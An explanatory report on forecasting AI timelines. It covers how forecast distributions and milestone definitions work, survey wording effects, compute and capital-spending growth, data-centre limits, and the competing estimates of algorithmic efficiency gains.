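# Forecasting AI timelines from hardware and algorithmic progress, and how far breakthroughs shift them

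## What an AI timeline forecast says and what it is made of

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. Forecasters most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). Forecasters today survey researchers, run prediction markets, build models around the growth of computing power, and extrapolate trends in test results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from several of these methods had moved over the past five years from around mid-century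 toward the near term. It also described the field as immature. Too few AGI forecasts have come due to show whose probabilities are reliable.

### Reading the distribution

News reports usually quote one year from a forecast, nearly always the median, which is the date with half of the probability before it. The median doesn't show how the probability is spread across other years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Ruth and Omar both put their median for AGI at the end of 2036. Ruth thinks that current methods will either get there soon or stall for a long time, so she gives 30% by the end of 2029 and only 60% by 2050. Omar expects steady progress, so he gives 3% by the end of 2029 and 95% by 2050. Ruth's probability of AGI within three years is ten times Omar's, and that difference should matter far more to someone making a three-year plan than the median they share.

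Their forecasts would also change by different amounts if 2029 ended with no AGI and no other news. Ruth had put 30 of her 100 points on the years through 2029, which leaves 70, and 20 of those are on the years from 2030 to 2036. Her chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 50% to 29% (20 out of 70), and her median would move to after 2050. Omar's chance would fall from 50% to 48%, and his median would stay at about 2036.

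Published forecasts often have a long tail toward later dates. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for the full automation of coding. His median is five years after his 10% date, but his 90% date is more than fifty years after his median. Some lopsidedness is natural, since the event cannot happen in the past but can come arbitrarily late. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a less lopsided forecast for AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, with 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps some probability beyond 2045 for the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

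### The milestones

Alexander defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and of generalists with strong forecasting records, uses a much harder test. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could meet Alexander's definition years before it met the institute's, so two forecasts of "AGI" can differ widely even if the forecasters agree about the technology.

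The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's model, mostly works with narrower milestones. It generally uses "AGI" loosely to cover a range of milestones. In its August 2026 charts of how its forecasts have changed, however, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects an earlier milestone, the automated coder, well before that. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a more exact definition, which requires the AI, running on 5% of the company's computing power, to be as productive alone as today's human coders are without any AI.

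The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Besides writing code, researchers have to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a superhuman AI researcher matches the research taste of a company whose human researchers are all as good as its best one. Neither milestone requires an AI to practise law or run a shop, so a forecaster can consistently predict an early automated coder and a much later AGI.

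All these definitions concern what AI could do. Widespread use comes later, and forecasters have to estimate the delay separately. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

### How much the wording matters

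The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were about full automation of labour, achieved when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

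The combined forecast for all tasks reached 50% in 2047, and the one for all occupations reached it in 2116. These dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap has appeared in every round. The newest figures in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

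| Survey round | 50% year, all tasks | 50% year, all occupations | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they offer two possible explanations. First, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Second, before answering about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Dwelling on the hardest case may well push a date back. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Its wording did not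 include that requirement, though some respondents may have read it that way.

A smaller change in the question format also changed the answers. Half of the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied years, while the other half were given years and supplied probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities. Someone with a settled distribution in mind would give consistent answers in either format, so many respondents probably came up with an answer on the spot.

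The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. An average of 10% can arise because everyone gives 10%, or because a tenth of the respondents are nearly certain and the rest give almost no chance. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 round thinks the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its respondents.

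### Compute, efficiency and their product

Many timeline models start from countable quantities, such as training compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, that is, to set its internal numbers from data. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of that capacity is used for training over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the training compute is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

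Better methods let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when half the compute suffices. Effective compute joins the two quantities:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

A run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference year's therefore counts as about 10^26 effective FLOP. A developer using the reference year's methods would have needed about 10^26 FLOP to build an equally good model.

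Whether two models are "equally good" depends on which test is chosen to compare them. Methods that reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten on one test may reduce it by a factor of two on another. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own forecasting model, and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

### The arithmetic of growth

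Forecasters state growth rates as a doubling time, a yearly growth factor, or a number of orders of magnitude per year. A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year, so one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 4. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor.

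| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 10.0 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 15x | 3.1 months | 1.18 | 2.6 |

Yearly growth factors multiply. If physical compute grows 5x in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x, because there are five times as many operations and each accomplishes three times as much. Adding the factors to get 8x is a common mistake. Orders of magnitude can be added (0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18), which is one reason forecasters like them.

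Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do this calculation in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, with three annual growth factors: 1.5x for computing power per dollar, 2.5x for spending on hardware and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25x, which they round down to 10x, or one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

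Small differences in the yearly factor compound, so a ten-year projection of effective compute can be off by orders of magnitude even when every input looks reasonable. Without the rounding, the ten-year figure would be about 32 billion. The same report cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 6x a year instead of 3x. Using that estimate doubles the yearly product and makes the ten-year total about a thousand times larger (2^10 = 1,024).

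### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else holds, and people can easily leave out that assumption when they quote the number. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the overall probability passing 50% around 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough, because they combine medians from separate questions and the 50% date assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065, but 2050 is clearly too early as an unconditional expert median.

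Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 if nobody slows development. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow it, and in that case gives only a 10% chance of AGI by 2031. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. She could honestly publish either number. If she published the 50%, another forecaster who published an unconditional 38% would look more sceptical, even though the two might agree on every point. To convert one figure into the other, readers need to know how likely she thinks a slowdown is and what chance she gives AGI by 2031 if it happens.

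In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed no such slowdowns, so its new dates may not be directly comparable with its old ones. This assumption also matters more now. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sarma and colleagues would like to see more conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

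### How the parts fit together

A timeline forecast uses a model to convert growth in physical compute and algorithmic efficiency into AI abilities or directly into a date. In the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters, one parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate) get easier. Partly for that reason, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, uses only 8 parameters. Surprises lead forecasters to revise the parameters, or sometimes the model itself. AI may also change how fast compute and efficiency grow by doing some of the research behind that growth. ETV Bharat reports that METR has found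 Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. If AI caused much of that speedup and keeps adding to it, a forecast that holds last year's growth rates fixed would give too late a date.

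## How fast computing power for AI is growing, and what could slow it

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Genewein and colleagues use about 4x a year over the past decade.

The trend is least certain after early 2025, because Epoch has little data on closed models from that period. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Indirect evidence suggests that growth continued. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

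### The factors behind the growth

The 5x yearly growth splits most simply into higher spending and better chips. The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5x a year, and performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for about one quarter.

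Chips improve in jumps. Performance per dollar barely changed through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new purchases. A rate measured over three years therefore depends a good deal on when the jumps happen. Epoch has also used a historical figure of about 1.3x a year for AI chips, while Genewein and colleagues use 1.5x in their calculation, an average for computing hardware over six decades.

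Growth can also be split into the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the length of the training run. In leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips grew 1.6x a year and total performance grew 2.5x, according to *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an item in the newsletter Superintelligence about an Epoch study. Performance per chip therefore grew about 1.6x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020.

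Supercomputer growth of 2.5x a year, multiplied by 1.4x for longer training runs, gives only 3.5x, well short of the 5x growth in training compute. The largest data centres have grown faster, at 3.3x a year since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count, which gives 4.6x with longer runs. These calculations are only a rough check on the 5x, because the figures cover different machines and different years, and a training run need not fill a whole data centre.

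| Factor | Growth per year | If spending levels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a leading run | 3.5x | Stops |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | Continues |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | Slows, but companies can keep old chips beside new ones |
| Performance per chip | about 1.6x | Continues, though better chips may cost more each |
| Length of run | 1.4x | Continues until runs last about nine months |

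The nine-month limit on training runs is economic. A very long run ties a developer to the chips and methods it started with, while a competitor who starts later with better ones can catch up. On current trends, Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips at once, but they would have to pay for those chips sooner.

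### Capital spending

Most of the money for AI hardware passes through a few very large companies. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had over $210 billion in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of this money goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance instead of new chips.

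If spending grows 1.84x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much performance, new computing power should grow about 2.7x a year. This is close to the growth in Epoch AI's count of chip sales. The total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

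The computing power used in the leading training runs has been growing about 5x a year, while the supply of new chips has been growing 2.5x a year. This can continue only if the leading developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips or keep devoting a larger share of their own chips to each run.

Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre operators will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report. Such near-term forecasts are somewhat credible because companies place orders well ahead. In February 2026 Epoch projected first-quarter spending of $155.1 billion, and actual spending was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch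 Brief* (2026).

However, the companies now spend nearly all the cash their operations bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, the same four spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report. A year earlier, their operating cash exceeded such spending by $144.3 billion. Money for further growth in spending has to come from higher revenue or outside investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, issued $28.7 billion of debt in the third quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

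Not all investors have welcomed this spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, although slower growth in its search business also worried investors (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Oracle, another large builder, expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

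### Sites, power and chips

Epoch measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. In November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for one training run, with the assumptions of the previous section's example (40% use of capacity for 100 days), the existing hardware could carry out about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's training took.

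In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months is growth of only about 2.2x a year, though Epoch describes the sites due around that time as a return to trend. Developers can get around the limit on a single site's size by linking several sites, but this is still uncommon.

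Electricity is one reason large sites take so long to build. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites approach one gigawatt each. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Developers building at that scale need land, permits and large grid connections, which they cannot get at short notice.

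Chips are scarce too. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Supply is increasing in response, at least for some chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

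### From an investment decision to a trained model

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes an average of about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch. If a company already had its land, permits and power connection and started construction in January 2027, the site would be ready around February 2029. Installing the chips might take from a few weeks to three months, judging by what the cloud company CoreWeave has disclosed about its sites. A six-month training run would then finish in the second half of 2029, and the developer would still have to test the model before releasing it.

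Developers will train most of the largest models released before 2029 at sites that already exist or are under construction. Forecasters can count those sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. For the record-holding sites, Epoch thinks its capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure, and its opening dates within three months, about 80% of the time. Contracts also make the near future easier to predict. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

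Forecasters have much less to count for 2030 and beyond. Companies have yet to make many of the decisions that will determine how much compute exists then, and will make them after seeing revenue figures that nobody has now. Uncertainty about growth should therefore widen sharply a few years out.

One developer's compute can change quickly even when the world's total does not. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips were already running, so neither company had to wait for construction.

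### Final runs, experiments and users

AI companies also use their compute for experiments and for serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research budget goes to the runs that produce released models. They used the IPO prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each released model, they converted an estimate of its training FLOP into dollars, using a range of assumptions about rental prices and how fully the developer used its chips. They compared the total with what the company had spent on research compute.

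| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for things like small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending. But it would take a very large correction to turn OpenAI's 10% into a majority.

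Serving users also takes a large share of computing power. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports based on the company's projections.

A company's largest training run can grow faster than its total compute for a time, because the company can give that run a larger share. A developer that uses 10% of its research compute on final runs could double the next run by raising that share to 20%, without buying more chips. From that starting point, such shifts can increase the run's size at most tenfold, and they leave less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms and, later, for any AI systems doing research. Total compute can also matter more than the largest run when experiments limit progress, so forecasters should track both.

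### Why growth may slow

Epoch's case for a slowdown starts from the share of the world's AI compute that leading developers already use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If all five developers grew at that pace from just under half, they would be using nearly all of the world's AI compute by mid-2028.

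After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep them growing 4x a year, capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from Epoch's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of world output even after several years of ordinary economic growth. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

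Those who expect computing power to keep growing usually argue that AI revenue will pay for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Its spending on compute is growing about 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Companies can also borrow against expected revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a data-centre programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion.

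Lenders took some direct risk on Anthropic, but a larger company partly protected most of that debt. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease over five years. Broadcom, which benefits from the deployment, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of it. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Google gave similar support for the data centres, and its own free cash flow is now negative.

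Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is compatible with its argument for a later slowdown, because raising $50 billion for one developer in 2026 is much easier than doubling a trillion-dollar industry every year after 2027. In the short run, extra money also does little to relieve a shortage of chips or grid connections, and may mostly raise prices.

The slowdown seems more likely than not, but it is hard to say when it will start. Longer training runs may stop contributing to growth around 2027, and the largest site may grow little before the end of that year. The limit on world supply would probably take effect later, between 2028 and 2030. The slowdown could come later if AI products keep spreading fast enough for revenue to justify each doubling of investment, or sooner if sales disappoint.

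### Two projections to the end of 2031

The table compares growth at 5x a year with growth from chip improvement alone, which is what a developer would get if it spent the same amount on its largest run every year. The middle column assumes two more years at 5x, then growth from chip improvement alone. All figures are multiples of the compute used in the largest run at the end of 2026.

| End of year | 5x a year | 5x until 2028, then 1.49x | 1.49x a year |
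| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 25 | 25 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 125 | 37 | 3.3 |
| 2030 | 625 | 56 | 4.9 |
| 2031 | 3,125 | 83 | 7.3 |

By 2031 the fast projection is more than 400 times the slow one. Growth that takes one year at the fast rate takes four years at the slow rate.

The fast projection becomes very expensive. If the largest run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026 and costs keep rising 3.5x a year, the largest run of 2031 would cost about $525 billion. If final runs were still about a tenth of research compute spending, that spending would exceed $5 trillion. Projecting five more years of 5x annual growth is therefore close to forecasting that AI will transform the economy by 2031, so it shouldn't be treated as a neutral default.

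The slow projection is probably too low, because companies have already committed to much more capacity for 2027 and 2028. They would also keep adding chips every year even if their spending stayed flat. If purchases had been growing 2.5x a year and then held steady in dollars, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, and would be about 13 times larger after five years if nobody retired old chips. Developers could use some of that stock for larger runs.

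Growth seems most likely to follow a path nearer the middle column, fast for about two years and much slower afterwards. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends mainly on compute should then give AGI a higher chance of arriving in each year up to about 2029 than in each year of the early 2030s. Better algorithms would soften the slowdown. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms together would cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year.

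## How algorithmic progress is measured

Analysts can count chips and data centres, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from the performance of finished models. They choose a level of performance on some test, find the least compute anyone used to reach it each year, and fit a trend to the decline.

Suppose the least compute any model needed to reach a certain score was 10^23 FLOP in 2021, 4 × 10^22 in 2022, 1.1 × 10^22 in 2023 and 4 × 10^21 in 2024. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 23.00, 22.60, 22.04 and 21.60, and the best straight line through them falls by 0.475 a year. Since 10^0.475 is about 3, the compute needed falls threefold each year, or halves every 7.6 months. An estimate from four points is sensitive to outliers, though. If an unusually efficient model had reached the score with 10^21 FLOP in 2024, the fitted line would show a 4.5-fold fall each year.

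Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. They re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, such results depend heavily on the level of performance the researcher picks. Early models could have reached a low level just by using more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant. They might have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach a high level, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

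### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They avoided picking a single level by fitting one equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. N_eff is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. D_eff is the amount of training text multiplied by a similar factor. The other letters are constants. The two factors represent better methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the product of the two factors is the gain in compute efficiency.

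"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best-performing versions of the paper's equation gave a halving time of 7.8 months, close to the 3x a year that forecasters usually quote. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and the paper cautions against extrapolating the trend that far.

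Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test scores instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then related ability C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. However, k varied widely across the three families, and estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1x to 50x.

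Other reasonable choices changed the estimate. The rate fell to between 2.7x and 3.5x when they estimated k from all models at once, and rose to 9x when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. They also compared models of roughly equal ability directly, as in the worked example, and got rates from 2x to 400x depending on the level of ability. They consider that method quite unreliable.

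The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researcher fitted lines through the models that set records for training efficiency between 2023 and 2025, and found gains of 16x to 60x a year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
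| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9x | 3x–40x |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | no single figure | 16x–60x |

### Why the estimates differ

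The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. A forecast of the first AGI needs an estimate of frontier progress, the gain that new methods give a developer training the most capable model yet. Catch-up progress can be much faster, because a follower can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The small model's training compute then does not include the compute used to train the stronger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers often do not disclose distillation.

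One reader, commenting on the MIRI post, called its figure an overestimate even for catch-up progress. The reader argued that developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that benchmark questions increasingly leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. The author replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was, but accepted that the comparison may be unfair if a model needs less training only because it uses more compute to answer. The author also responded to the suggestion that a few odd models drove the result, saying that gains of about 16x to 26x a year also appear at ability levels where those models play no part.

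Training efficiency also differs from efficiency at inference, when a finished model is run. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more compute up front but less for each later answer. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year, or by 13x. Those falls reflect cheaper hardware and price competition as well as better methods.

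The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3x a year for open models after removing hardware price declines. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the third is based on the cost of running models.

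The estimates also cover different stages of development. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do afterwards, including reasoning training. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using 10x more pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. Forecasters have to account for such gains separately if they use a pre-training rate, but not if they use a benchmark rate, which already includes them.

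Better data complicates all of these estimates. Models may need less compute because the text is cleaner or because better methods let them learn more from the same text, and researchers cannot separate these causes with the usual fits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gain may come from data quality, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. Continuing the trend would then depend partly on how much more good data developers can find or produce.

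### Compute and algorithms grew together

Even if researchers agreed on what to measure, they would struggle to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because methods improved and compute grew in nearly every year. Nobody has trained a 2014 design with a 2025 compute budget, so the data contain few comparisons in which only one of the two changed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. For a rough calculation, suppose training compute grew 5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest language models. The share of the rise due to better methods then depends on k.

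| Value of k | Rise due to compute | Rise left for methods | Implied efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1 family) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20x |
| 0.168 (average of families) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5x |
| 0.22 (all models together) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4x |

The same history of progress therefore fits an efficiency gain of either 2.4x or 20x a year. The middle value is more credible than either extreme. Ho, Denain and colleagues doubt the LLaMA 3.1 result, and say that estimating k from all models together wrongly attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. But their average comes from three families with four models each.

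A further problem, described by Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are, for example in small experiments. If developers with better methods also use more data, a statistical fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The fit could also overestimate progress, because a company with excellent methods might take the lead with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a bigger one.

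Whitfill simulated data in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The standard fit estimated 16.5% a year when methods and data size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He says these exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

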